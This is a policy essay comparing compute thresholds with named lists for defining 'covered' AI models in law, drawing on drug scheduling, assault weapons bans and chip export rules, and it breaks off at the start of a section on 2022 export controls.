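# Defining Covered AI Models in Law: Thresholds versus Named Lists

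## Two ways to define a regulated class, and how to judge them

A covered model is an AI model to which a particular law's duties or restrictions apply. A law that regulates only some models has to define which ones, and drafters have two basic ways of doing so. An intensional definition, or definition by criterion, states the properties a model must have to be covered, such as a certain amount of computation in training or a certain level of skill at finding flaws in software. An extensional definition, or named list, lists the covered models individually. Legislatures and agencies faced the same choice with drugs, firearms and computer chips well before anyone proposed to regulate AI models. The choice affects how long a definition keeps serving its purpose as technology changes, and how easily a manufacturer can avoid regulation with a near-miss product, one that falls just outside the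 definition but does much the same as the products inside it.

### Foundation models, frontier models and training compute

Most of the AI laws that raise this problem concern foundation models, which are general-purpose models that are built with large amounts of data and computation and serve as the base for many applications. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, reserves the term "frontier models" for the most capable foundation models. Its examples for March 2025 were eight models from eight companies, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Developers have since released stronger models, so the term now covers different systems even though its meaning hasn't changed.

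During training, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on a large body of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The figure 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations, recurs in American measures. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about four months to complete that many. Compute appeals to legislators because models tend to become more capable as developers use more of it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024) gives this as the main reason for using compute in a definition.

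### From logic to statute

The distinction between a criterion and a list comes from logic. In their 1662 textbook, known as the Port-Royal Logic, Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole distinguished a general idea's comprehension, the attributes essential to it, from its extension, the things it applies to. The comprehension of "triangle", for example, includes having three lines and three angles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Port Royal Logic* explains that the attributes determine the members, and that an idea with more attributes applies to fewer things. "Mammal" has every attribute of "animal" and some more, so it applies to fewer creatures. Similarly, a drafter can narrow a regulated class by adding a condition to its definition with "and", or widen it by adding an alternative with "or".

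In an 1892 paper, Gottlob Frege observed that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, yet a person who learns that the morning star is the evening star has learned something. He concluded that an expression has a sense as well as a reference, and that two expressions can share a reference but differ in sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* adds that if "the number of the planets" simply meant nine, scientists could have counted the planets by analysing language. A legislature may likewise learn that the models trained with the most compute are also the most dangerous, but that would be a discovery about the world, and careful wording cannot guarantee that it will hold for models nobody has built yet.

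The modern terms are Rudolf Carnap's. In *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), he took the extension of a predicate to be the class of individuals it applies to, and its intension to be the property it expresses. Two predicates have the same extension if they apply to the same individuals, but they have the same intension only if this follows from the rules of the language alone. "Human" and "featherless biped" in fact apply to the same creatures, but a featherless biped could exist that was not human, so their intensions differ. On this approach, an intension is a function that returns, for each possible state of the world, the class of things that have the property in that state.

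Replacing Carnap's possible states with successive years makes the legal difference exact. If C(t) is the set of models that meet a criterion in year t, and L is a named list, then C(t) can change every year, while L stays the same until someone amends it.

Suppose that in early 2025 one legislature regulated any model trained using more than 10^26 FLOP, and another named every publicly released model then above that line, which meant about one. On the day of enactment, both statutes would have covered the same models, so L = C(2025). By the next year, the criterion would have automatically covered any new model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, while the list would still have named only the original model. The most capable models of 2024 had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, so C(2024) was empty. A legislature could have enacted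 the criterion that year to cover future models, but it would have had no models to list.

Two criteria can also cover the same models at first and different ones later. The final version of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. At the time, any training run that large cost more than $100 million, so the cost condition changed the definition of "covered model" (its intension) without changing which models it covered (its extension). If the bill had become law and compute had kept getting cheaper, the cost condition would eventually have begun to exclude models.

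A legislature can assign a meaning to a term, whereas logicians mostly analyse words that already have a use. The Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions* describes legislative definitions as stipulative, meaning that they set what a term means in the text. The United States Code alone defines more than 25,000 terms, and Price (2013) argues in *Wagging, Not Barking* that some of these definitions do more than clarify, because they assign rights or obligations to a group of people or things. "Covered model" is a term of this kind. It had no settled ordinary meaning to clarify, and statutes use it to attach duties to some models and not to others.

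Drafters already mix the two forms. The *Commonwealth Legislative Drafting Manual* has a sample definition of "oil" that sets a criterion, crude petroleum in an unrefined state. Its sample definition of "theatre" names two kinds of member, a cinema and a concert hall, and then extends the class to similar places of entertainment. The NSW Government's *Legislative Definitions* also distinguishes exhaustive definitions from inclusive ones. If a list of models is exhaustive, the law does not apply to a model left off it, but if the list is inclusive, a court may still find that the model is covered.

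A list can also define a regulated class by what it leaves out. The US Toxic Substances Control Act restricts the manufacture of any "new chemical substance", and the Environmental Protection Agency keeps an inventory of the chemicals that manufacturers make or have made in the country. A chemical counts as new if it is not in the inventory, so a gap in the list leads to more regulation instead of less.

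### Proxies and their errors

Compute thresholds are meant to address risks such as the possibility that a model might help an amateur make a chemical weapon. Compute serves as a proxy, an easily measured property used in place of the one that matters. It stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that definitions built on nested proxies are especially prone to drift from their original purpose, since either link can fail. Better algorithms can produce a highly capable model with little compute, and a highly capable model can turn out to be low-risk.

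Drafters accept the chain from training compute to capabilities to risk of harm because each step is harder to measure than the one before. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, and an inspector can verify it afterwards. Developers can generally observe capabilities only once the model exists, and benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to test models, are a poor measure of a general-purpose model's broad abilities. Risk is the hardest to measure because the science of safety evaluation is young.

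The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave the standard account of over-inclusive and under-inclusive rules in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule uses a generalisation to serve some purpose. For example, a restaurant owner might ban dogs to spare customers a nuisance. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a quiet guide dog that would bother nobody, and under-inclusive because it does nothing about other animals or a shouting guest. Similarly, an AI definition is over-inclusive if it covers models that do not pose the harm the law is meant to prevent, and under-inclusive if it misses models that do. In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues named eight frontier models when a 10^26 threshold covered about one public model, which gives a sense of the possible gap. The threshold was under-inclusive only if the other seven posed the harm that a given law was meant to prevent, and their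 inclusion on a list of capable models does not establish that.

Schauer argues that a rule would have no effect if officials could correct such errors by disregarding it whenever it conflicted with its purpose, because everyone would then have to argue from the purpose in each case. A rule that people can rely on will therefore produce some errors. How much error is tolerable depends on what the definition triggers. Over-inclusion does little harm when a covered developer only has to file a report. It does great harm when the law forbids release, and under-inclusion then matters more too, because firms have a stronger motive to stay outside the definition.

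Named lists have the same two errors, but the errors arise differently. If a legislature examines every model before naming it, the list can start with few errors. As developers release new models, the list omits more and more models that should be covered, and a listed model that later proves harmless stays covered until someone removes it. A criterion starts with the errors of its proxy, which may grow quickly or slowly depending on how long the proxy keeps predicting harm.

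Language adds a further difficulty, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly applies to an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it applies to a bicycle or a motorized toy car, and a dictionary cannot settle the question. Hart argued that better drafting cannot remove the problem altogether, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee.

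A dispute over electric motors illustrates open texture. Congress authorised the US Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". In 2010 the department defined these as motors of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower, and the manufacturers' trade association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the department's definition. Numbers reduce this kind of doubt but do not eliminate it. Under a compute threshold, people can still dispute which operations count as training. Under a named list, they can dispute whether a listing covers derived models, which developers make by fine-tuning the listed model or training another model on its outputs.

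### When to settle the content

Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards, a distinction easily confused with the one between criteria and lists. The legal economist Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), defined it by timing alone. A rule's content is set before people act, while a standard's is set afterwards, when a court or agency applies it. His *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) illustrates this by contrasting a law that lists the hazardous substances nobody may release into the water supply with one that bans releasing "hazardous substances" and leaves a tribunal to decide, after a spill, which substances count.

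Rules cost more to write. Somebody must do the studies and fix the safe levels before the law takes effect. After that they are cheaper to use, because companies, inspectors and judges can look up the answer instead of working it out. They also tend to produce better compliance, since people can conform only to what they are able to predict. The extra cost of writing falls once, and the savings recur with each use. If F is the extra cost of settling the content in advance, s the average saving each time someone applies the law, and n the number of times, a rule is worth having when

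n × s > F.

Kaplow uses waste disposal as an example. Dry cleaners are numerous and small, and each would struggle to find out what its fluids do to groundwater, so the law should specify the permitted disposal methods. For a chemical that hardly anyone uses, the study needed to write such a rule might cost more than it saved.

Frontier models resemble the rare chemical in that few companies train them. But n is the number of decisions made under the law, not the number of lawsuits, and Kaplow stresses that a field with few reported disputes may still contain a great many people who are complying. A university group or start-up that checks whether it is outside the law applies the definition just as the largest developer does. For these groups, a fixed line saves a lot of effort and has little downside. The argument for leaving the law's content open is stronger at the top of the range, where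 there are few models, each differs from the last, and an authority can study them individually.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and no longer in force, defined "dual-use foundation model" by both a standard and a rule. The general definition depended on high performance at tasks that threaten security, which someone would have had to judge. The interim definition, pending a more detailed one from the Department of Commerce, used a threshold of 10^26 operations for general-purpose models. Both definitions are criteria, but lists can also use a standard or a rule, which gives four combinations.

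| | Content fixed in advance | Content settled later |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Any model trained using more than 10^26 FLOP | Any model that performs highly at tasks posing a serious risk to security |
| Named list | A schedule of models in the statute | A power to add models to the class one at a time, as officials assess them |

The bottom right-hand cell describes designation, an official decision that a particular product or company belongs to the regulated class. The difference between the columns is a matter of degree. Under Kaplow's analysis, even a vague phrase about high performance would be close to a rule if every developer knew that the regulator relied on one published benchmark. A court's first decision on the phrase has a similar effect, since later developers can read it.

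Precision is a separate matter, because a drafter can write a detailed rule or a blunt one. Tax codes draw far finer distinctions than a jury would if simply asked what a fair tax was, although people often suppose that standards are subtle and rules crude. A law that imposes one penalty on all pollutants deters the mild ones too much and the severe ones too little, and a law that put identical duties on every model above a single threshold would have the same problem. More detail can help, but only if the people concerned find it worthwhile to learn.

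### Five tests for a definition

Five questions help in judging a definition: whether it tracks the risk, whether developers can easily avoid it, whether they can know in advance if they are covered, whether the authorities can revise it, and how much discretion it gives officials. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* weighs similar considerations when it compares compute, capability and risk as elements of a definition.

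A definition tracks risk if it keeps over- and under-inclusion low, even as technology changes. A definition that does this when enacted can fail two years later. Capability tracks risk better than compute does, because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. This advantage shrinks if the available tests measure capability badly.

Avoidance differs from ordinary under-inclusion because it is deliberate. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure ceases to be a good one once it becomes a target, applies to any threshold that a company knows about and wants to stay under. The test is how much a developer must give up to fall outside the definition. If a developer can stay under a compute threshold only by training a weaker model, avoidance does no harm and may even serve the law's purpose. But if a more efficient method produces an equally dangerous model below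 the threshold, the definition has failed. Training compute is harder to manipulate than other technical inputs, such as the number of parameters or the size of the dataset. Under a named list, avoidance depends on how different a successor must be before the old name no longer covers it.

Advance notice matters to the public as well as to companies. A firm that cannot tell whether a law covers it may comply needlessly, or may fail to comply and face an unexpected penalty, while the public gets weaker protection and more litigation. A duty that applies during training needs a definition that a developer can check before training starts. Compute meets that condition, but measured capability generally does not. A list gives perfect notice to whoever is on it, but none to a developer who wonders whether its next model will be added. Clear notice can also make a law easier to avoid, because a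 company that can see exactly where the line is can plan around it. Kaplow concedes that some uncertainty may be desirable in the case of tax evasion because it keeps people from predicting the law too well.

How quickly a definition can be revised depends partly on who wrote it. A US agency can usually amend a regulation faster than Congress can amend a statute, but the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure still takes from several months to several years. The scope of the agency's power to revise matters as much as its speed. Bommasani and colleagues recommend letting policymakers replace the metric itself if necessary, as well as adjust the threshold. A rule that may be revised is less useful for long-term planning, but Kaplow answers that guidance lasting a few years is still worth having, and that standards also change, only less visibly.

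Discretion is the hardest of the five criteria to score because more of it is not always worse. Officials need some to respond to a model that no one foresaw. Executive Order 14110 gave the Department of Commerce wide freedom to choose the technical conditions for its reporting rules, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency set new compute figures only within a formula that the legislature controlled. If the California agency had found that compute no longer predicted capability, it could only have picked a new compute figure. The broader grant avoids that problem but lets unelected officials decide which models the law covers. A power to name individual models gives officials even more discretion, because they can burden one company and spare its rival. A court reviewing their decision has little to check it against unless the statute also sets criteria for adding and removing models.

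## What happened when drug and firearm laws named products

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 regulates drugs mainly by naming them on five lists called schedules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), Schedule I is the strictest and covers substances with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. People may make or possess these substances only for federally approved research. Drugs in Schedules II to V have medical uses and carry progressively lower risks. Fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid that doctors prescribe for pain, is in Schedule II, and cough medicines with a little codeine are in Schedule V. Congress can add a drug by passing a law, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can add one by formal rulemaking or, temporarily, by emergency order.

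The Act's criteria, such as potential for abuse, guide the officials who write the schedules. A seller only has to compare a drug's name with the list. The list gives pharmacists and manufacturers clear notice, but anyone who wants to stay outside the law can also see which compounds to avoid. A new compound with every property of a Schedule I drug is not in Schedule I until someone adds it.

The European Union's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), counted 50 new psychoactive substances that first appeared in Europe in 2025, about one a week, which brought the number it monitors to 1,050. Some may be old compounds that only recently began to sell, so the count probably overstates how many chemists are inventing, but they have to be added to a list by name either way. At that pace, an authority that took a year to assess and list each substance would always be about 50 behind.

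### "Substantially similar"

Congress tried to cover unlisted drugs with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. Courts must treat an unlisted drug as a Schedule I drug if the seller intends people to consume it and it is enough like a drug in Schedule I or II. The definition has three parts: a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug; a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect that is substantially similar or greater; and a seller's claim or intention that the drug will have such an effect. The drafting leaves some doubt about how these parts combine. In the leading case, the government accepted that it had to prove a similar structure and either a similar effect or a claimed or intended one.

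The analogue test is a criterion that depends on a list, because it compares a new drug with a listed one. It covers a close variant of a listed drug from the first day of sale, with no official action. But it is hard to decide how similar a drug must be to count as "substantially similar". NACDL's *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a brief from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, argued that federal appeals courts used several markedly different tests of structural similarity, and attributed this to the wording of the Act and the lack of any scientific consensus on the term. In Kaplow's terms, Congress had added a standard to a set of rules. A seller could look up whether a drug was listed, but might not learn whether an unlisted drug was an analogue until a jury decided.

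The case that prompted the brief began in 2011 at a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. Stephen McFadden supplied the store with "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine or methamphetamine. He had evidently read the statute, because some of his labels read "not for human consumption" and others listed controlled substances and said the product contained neither them nor their analogues. A jury convicted him on all nine counts despite the labels.

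The U.S. Supreme Court vacated the judgment in 2015 because the trial judge had told the jury too little about what McFadden had to know. Prosecutors can prove the necessary knowledge in two ways. They can show that the defendant knew the substance was controlled under the 1970 or the 1986 Act, even if he did not know which substance it was. Or they can show that he knew which analogue he was selling, even if he did not know its legal status. Chief Justice John Roberts doubted the second route, because a person can know which drug he has without knowing that it is controlled. His example was a pair of cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, of which only hydrocodone is a controlled substance.

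McFadden had also argued that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague unless the Court adopted his more demanding reading of the knowledge requirement. Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, a law must give a person of ordinary intelligence a reasonable opportunity to know what it prohibits, and courts can strike down a law that doesn't. Vague wording also gives police and prosecutors too much freedom to choose whom to pursue. The Court replied that the text was not ambiguous, and that in any case requiring proof of knowledge reduces vagueness and limits prosecutors' discretion.

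That protection makes prosecution harder, because the government has to prove the seller's state of mind as well as what was in the packet. According to the DEA, treating opioids related to fentanyl as analogues may control them less effectively than naming them in a schedule. New chemistry does not make the "substantially similar" test obsolete, but officials have to apply it one case at a time, often after the harm has occurred. A law that covered any AI model "substantially similar" to a named one would raise another version of the question about structure and effect, because two models can have much the same skills and quite different designs, and a developer can train two models of the same design to do different things.

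### Scheduling a whole class of drugs

In February 2018 the DEA tried a more exact criterion. It temporarily placed in Schedule I every substance whose chemical structure is related to fentanyl's in specified ways, except fentanyl itself and any relative that already had its own entry. The class is finite but includes thousands of chemicals. A chemist can check a molecule against the definition without judging whether it is similar enough, and the definition covers compounds nobody has yet made.

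Congress extended the temporary order several times and made the class permanent in July 2025 through the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025). To help people apply the definition, the Attorney General may publish a list of substances that meet it, but a substance that meets the definition is in Schedule I even if the list omits it.

The class suited enforcement better than it suited pharmacology. Nobody knows the effects, potential for abuse or medical value of many of its members, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that this is why the DEA did not schedule the whole class permanently by its ordinary procedure. Critics object that the definition may cover inactive substances and may miss dangerous opioids with other structures. A harmless drug in Schedule I stays there until the DEA completes a rulemaking or Congress passes a law.

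The executive branch had foreseen this problem. Its proposal, discussed at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), would have scheduled the class permanently and added a quick way to move any substance that proved less dangerous. More than 100 civil rights groups still objected, because class-wide scheduling would expose more people to mandatory minimum sentences. Human Rights Watch's *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances* (2021), a joint letter to Congress, warned that it would worsen pretrial detention, mass incarceration and racial disparities in prisons. Right on Crime, a conservative criminal justice reform campaign, thought that simply extending the order could lead to unjust prosecutions, but that letting it lapse would sacrifice any deterrent effect. The HALT Fentanyl Act provides no quick way to remove harmless substances, and it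 expressly applies mandatory minimum sentences to certain offences involving the class. Some rival bills would have provided one, and one of those bills would also have let courts resentence people if the government later removed the drug from Schedule I.

The broad definition also burdened researchers. A scientist needs a Schedule I registration to handle an untested compound, even to find out whether it is dangerous, inert or useful. Right on Crime warned that a plain extension could hinder valuable research, and Congress partly accepted the point. Under the 2025 Act, researchers with certain federal funding or a federal exemption to investigate a new drug can use a simpler process. Those already registered for Schedule I or II research can start within 30 days of notifying the DEA, and the agency has 45 days to act on a complete notice from other eligible researchers. Scientists with a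 Schedule I research registration who are already studying a substance when it is added to the schedule can continue if they apply within 90 days. These provisions ease the burden of over-inclusion but don't narrow the definition.

It is hard to tell how much the class definition achieved. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* reports that federal courts sentenced two people for trafficking in substances from the class in the 2019 fiscal year and one in 2020, against 895 and 1,023 for fentanyl itself. Perhaps the order deterred traffickers from trying new relatives of fentanyl, or perhaps they had little reason to try them while ordinary fentanyl was easy to get. Fentanyl-related overdoses kept rising under the temporary order, but deaths don't show whether it worked, because fentanyl itself was already illegal to traffic.

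Meanwhile, EUDA found potent new synthetic opioids among the substances it monitors. Modern Ghana's *Europe faces growing threat from synthetic opioids and new drugs, report warns* describes particular concern about nitazenes, which have turned up in fake tranquillisers and in street cocaine and heroin. Nitazenes act on the body much as fentanyl does but belong to a different chemical family, so no definition based on fentanyl's structure will cover them, however many variations it includes. A structural definition works only within the family its drafters had in mind. Nitazenes arrived after the fentanyl controls, but the controls may not have caused their spread, since traffickers also respond to cost, supply and the laws of other countries.

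A bill in Congress, the Modernizing Drug Enforcement Act of 2019, would instead have added to Schedule I a class of opioids defined by how they act in the body. Such a definition can cover nitazenes as well as relatives of fentanyl. It also fits morphine, a standard painkiller, so a drafter who defines drugs by their effects must decide which useful ones to exempt.

### The UK's blanket ban

The United Kingdom went further in that direction. Its Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 controls some drugs by name and others through generic definitions of chemical families. In December 2016 the government used a generic definition to control what it called the "third generation" of synthetic cannabinoids, drugs that imitate cannabis, and had to exclude several related compounds with legitimate medicinal uses. By then a much broader law was also in force. According to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive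 Substances Act 2016* (2018), one of that law's main aims was to end the game of "cat and mouse", in which slightly altered drugs appeared each time the government banned the previous ones.

The 2016 Act applies to any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That alone would cover coffee and beer, so the Act exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs already controlled under the 1971 Act, with separate protections for health care and research. Its list is of exclusions, like the inventory of existing chemicals under the US Toxic Substances Control Act. Defining drugs by their effect makes the law much harder to escape by redesign. A chemist can alter a molecule to leave a structural class and keep its effect, but a molecule with no psychoactive effect would be no use to buyers.

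Disputes shifted to whether a substance was exempt and whether prosecutors could prove it was psychoactive. Several defendants who sold nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, claimed that it was an exempt medicinal product. The Court of Appeal rejected this claim for canisters that were not made for medical use and that the sellers intended purely for recreation. In a later case, the court held that the gas was psychoactive. For a new compound, prosecutors may have to commission laboratory tests to show that the Act applies. The Act seems to have done little harm to legitimate trades. By November 2018, the Home Office knew of no evidence of damage to exempt activities, and the government had not needed to change the list of exemptions.

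The ban had a large effect on open sales. Within six months, police had identified 332 retailers that no longer sold the drugs and 31 specialist "head shops" that had closed. Before the ban, the National Crime Agency knew of 104 ordinary websites selling them from the UK. When the ban took effect, the owners took down 38 of these sites, stopped all sales or removed the drugs from 30, said they were moving 17 to the EU and left 19 active. By August 2017 only three of those 19 remained. Use fell considerably among adults, especially those aged 16 to 24, and the Home Office thought the Act was probably the main reason.

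Other results were worse. Street dealers took over much of the trade. Use in prisons continued and in some cases rose, and the review found no significant change among children under 16. Deaths linked to the drugs fell in England and Wales but increased significantly in Scotland. The Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), by Transform, a charity that campaigns for the legal regulation of drugs, describes the same review as an admission of extensive failure. The Home Office and Transform were largely weighing the same findings differently. Even the favourable trends are uncertain evidence that the Act worked, because the review could not compare the UK with a similar place that had no ban, and the government moved some important drugs from one Act to the other during the period.

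New substances also kept appearing, although the blanket definition meant that inventing one no longer helped anyone get round the 2016 Act. The Home Office suggested that drug makers, who sell to many countries, may still gain by evading other countries' lists, and may also want to avoid the UK's own 1971 Act, which has heavier penalties. In England and Wales in 2017, the average prison sentence was 8 months for supplying a drug under the 2016 Act, compared with 45 months for making or supplying a drug in the most serious class under the 1971 Act. A broad definition does not stop makers from designing products to fall just outside the law if a harsher law alongside it still depends on narrower definitions.

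The lighter penalties also help explain how the UK could use so broad a definition. Possession under the 2016 Act is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody, so an ordinary user does not have to know whether a powder meets a legal test. The American class definition is narrower but can lead to a long mandatory sentence. The 2016 Act worked best against businesses that traded openly. A company that sells access to a large AI model is more like a high street shop than a street dealer, so the British results may understate how well a broad criterion would work on major developers. The results are less reassuring about people who share model files privately.

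### California's list of guns

Legislators had a different reason to prefer names in firearm law. In January 1989 a gunman killed five children at a school in Stockton, California, with an AK-47-type semiautomatic rifle, which reloads itself and fires once for each pull of the trigger. The first bills defined "assault weapons" by a criterion covering any semiautomatic rifle of a common type that could take a detachable magazine of 20 rounds or more. Opponents said this would ban some hunting rifles. To win a key committee vote, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, the state's lower house, replaced the criterion with a list of about 40 guns by maker and model. The Assembly passed that version by 41 votes to 38, the minimum needed for passage.

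The California Supreme Court concluded in *Kasler v. Lockyer* (2000) that the ban would apparently not have passed when it did if its supporters had insisted on a general definition. With a list, legislators could see exactly which guns they were restricting and could tell hunters that theirs were safe from the ban. But John Van de Kamp, the state's attorney general at the time, warned that manufacturers could get round a list by renaming a gun or making simple cosmetic changes to it.

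The final law therefore included a way to add copies. The Attorney General could ask certain courts to declare an unlisted gun an assault weapon if it was identical to a listed gun except for "slight modifications", or if it was a listed gun that the maker had redesigned, renamed or renumbered. The state had to prove its case, and the judge could not add a gun merely because it looked similar. The procedure did not cover independently designed guns, even those as powerful as the listed ones.

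Gun owners found the list hard to use. According to a state Senate committee report, about 90% of the people who had to register listed weapons missed the original deadline of January 1991. The committee thought it far more likely that they were unaware of the deadline, or that their guns were on the list, than that they were making a political protest. Some of the names were also unreliable. In the state's identification guide, officials wrote that they had never found a gun marked "M78S", one of the listed models, and that the gun pictured "may be" the right one.

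### Who decides what is a copy

A city ordinance in Columbus, Ohio, failed for the same reason. It banned 34 rifles, 3 shotguns and 9 pistols by name, along with other models by the same manufacturer that had "slight modifications or enhancements". In *Springfield Armory v. City of Columbus* (1994), a federal appeals court struck it down as unconstitutionally vague. A gun's accuracy, size, magazine capacity and ammunition can all change, and the judges asked how an ordinary buyer could know which changes were slight. They also thought it irrational to ban certain brands while leaving similar guns by other makers on sale.

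Opponents of California's law made both complaints in *Kasler*, and lost. They argued that the list denied equal protection because it treated owners of almost identical guns differently. The court replied that a legislature needs only a rational basis for such a distinction and may deal with a problem one step at a time. Connecticut's highest court had already taken a similar view of that state's list, which a senator there had complained got lawmakers condemned both for the guns they left out and for the ones they kept in. On this reasoning, a list can leave out many similar products and still be constitutional, though it may still be ineffective.

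For the court, whether the wording was too vague depended on who had to apply it. The Columbus law was unconstitutional because buyers had to judge for themselves whether a modification was slight, and risked prosecution if they were wrong. California's law used almost the same phrase but was acceptable because the Attorney General and a judge made that decision. The state then had to publish an updated list within 90 days, and owners only had to read it.

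A year later, the California Supreme Court's decision in *Harrott v. County of Kings* (2001) showed the limits of this solution. Harrott, a lawyer, had accepted a gun collection as payment from clients, and the county sheriff refused to hand over one of the rifles. The statute covered "all AK series" rifles, and a 1991 amendment had extended "series" to variations with only minor differences from a listed model, regardless of manufacturer. The state's own expert agreed that this rifle had only minor differences from a listed one, but he testified that it was not an AK series weapon, because its markings did not match any in the official guide.

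The court ruled, by four votes to two, that a judge could not treat a rifle as part of the series until the Attorney General had put it on the published list. Otherwise an owner could check the list regularly and still commit a crime. Because one trial court's decision does not bind another, a hunter might also be arrested for carrying a rifle that was lawful in one county into the next. The court added that judges should read unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused, a principle called the rule of lenity.

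Chief Justice Ronald George, dissenting, thought the majority's rule created the loophole the legislature had tried to close. Makers and importers kept issuing AK rifles under new names, and the legislature had written "including but not limited to" because it knew that no list could keep up. The majority's rule gives owners better notice than George's would, but it covers fewer rifles, because each variation of a listed rifle is lawful, as far as the list is concerned, until an official names it. Congress made the opposite choice in the HALT Fentanyl Act, under which a person can still go to prison for selling a substance missing from the official list.

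The statute listed the AK47 by name, but even a name that precise did not settle Harrott's own case. By the time the case reached the state's highest court, the Attorney General was arguing that the rifle was an AK47, and the judges sent that question back to the trial court.

### From names to features

Meanwhile, California had added a definition based on features in a 1999 amendment, an approach it had rejected in 1989. The definition covers, for example, a semiautomatic centerfire rifle that can take a detachable magazine and has a conspicuous pistol grip. The legislature kept the list and the procedure for copies, so the law could now cover a gun in three ways. The new definition applied to any gun that met it, regardless of maker or name.

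Designers could also see from the features test which parts to change. Companies began to sell rifles whose magazines came out only with a tool, so the magazines did not count as detachable, and in 2016 the legislature amended the definition to include these rifles. Avoiding the features test was harder than avoiding the list, because a maker had to alter the gun, whereas under the list it could start by changing the name. But altering the gun was not much of a burden if it still did the same job.

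The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 combined these methods from the start. Congress named 18 models and variations, banned "copies or duplicates" of them, and added a test that covered other semiautomatics with two or more military-style features. It also exempted several hundred hunting and sporting guns by name. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), written for the research arm of the Justice Department, reports that federal officials had identified 118 prohibited models and variations by the end of 1997, so the general provisions covered many more guns than Congress had named.

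The clause on copies covered less than its wording might suggest, because federal authorities concentrated on exact copies. An early draft had also banned "substantial substitutes", but legislators dropped the phrase to win support for the bill. Dropping it avoided the kind of dispute that later arose over drug analogues, but it also allowed manufacturers to sell close variants of banned guns. Intratec, which made the banned TEC-9 pistol, brought out the AB-10, whose initials stood for "after ban". It lacked two of the TEC-9's outward features but was otherwise identical. Colt sold a version of its banned AR-15 rifle with one military-style feature, one fewer than the test required.

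These products passed because the features had little to do with how the guns worked. Koper and his co-authors considered the ability to take a large magazine perhaps the most important functional feature of many assault weapons, and the law limited new magazines separately. Opponents of the ban also argued that the features were largely cosmetic and that the guns worked like any other semiautomatic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*. In 1998 the Clinton administration used a more functional criterion when it prohibited imports of 58 more foreign rifles, which were legal under the 1994 test but could take large magazines made for military rifles.

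The British drug law and the American features test both used criteria instead of lists, so that choice does not explain why the drug law was so much harder to design around. People bought the drugs for their psychoactive effect, but few gun buyers needed a bayonet mount, and a manufacturer could remove it at almost no cost. Training compute lies somewhere between the two, since customers pay for a model's abilities and not for the operations used to produce them.

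After the ban, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by between 17% and 72% in the six cities that Koper and colleagues examined, mostly because of a decline in the use of assault pistols. They found no clear fall in the use of assault rifles, partly because such crimes were rare and partly because very similar rifles had replaced the banned ones. Until at least the late 1990s, steady or rising use of other guns with large magazines offset the decline in assault weapon use.

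Not all of this can be blamed on the definition. By most estimates, assault weapons were used in only about 2% of gun crimes before the ban, and Congress let owners keep or sell the roughly 1.5 million already in private hands. Crime figures might have been similar even with a perfect definition. The AB-10 and the altered Colt are better evidence of the wording's effects, because each was a direct response to it. The evaluators also noted that past debates in Congress about extending the ban had tended to raise the price and production of the guns under discussion. Manufacturers could therefore respond to a new definition before it became law, and the guns they made before then were likely to be exempt. The federal ban expired in September 2004.

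## What happened when laws set a numeric limit

A numeric limit is less open to dispute than a phrase such as "substantially similar" or "slight modifications". An exporter can calculate a chip's score, and a laboratory can measure how much of a chemical a sweet contains. But a numeric limit can fail in two ways. A manufacturer may redesign a product to score just below the limit while keeping most of what made it harmful. Or the limit may apply to the wrong property, so a harmful product can score far below it. A stricter limit may catch the redesigned product, but it won't help if the law uses the wrong property.

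### Chips built to fit the 2022 export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China by requiring a licence for any chip that met two conditions. The bureau, part of the US Department of Commerce, wanted to stop Chinese developers from using the chips to train AI models with military uses.

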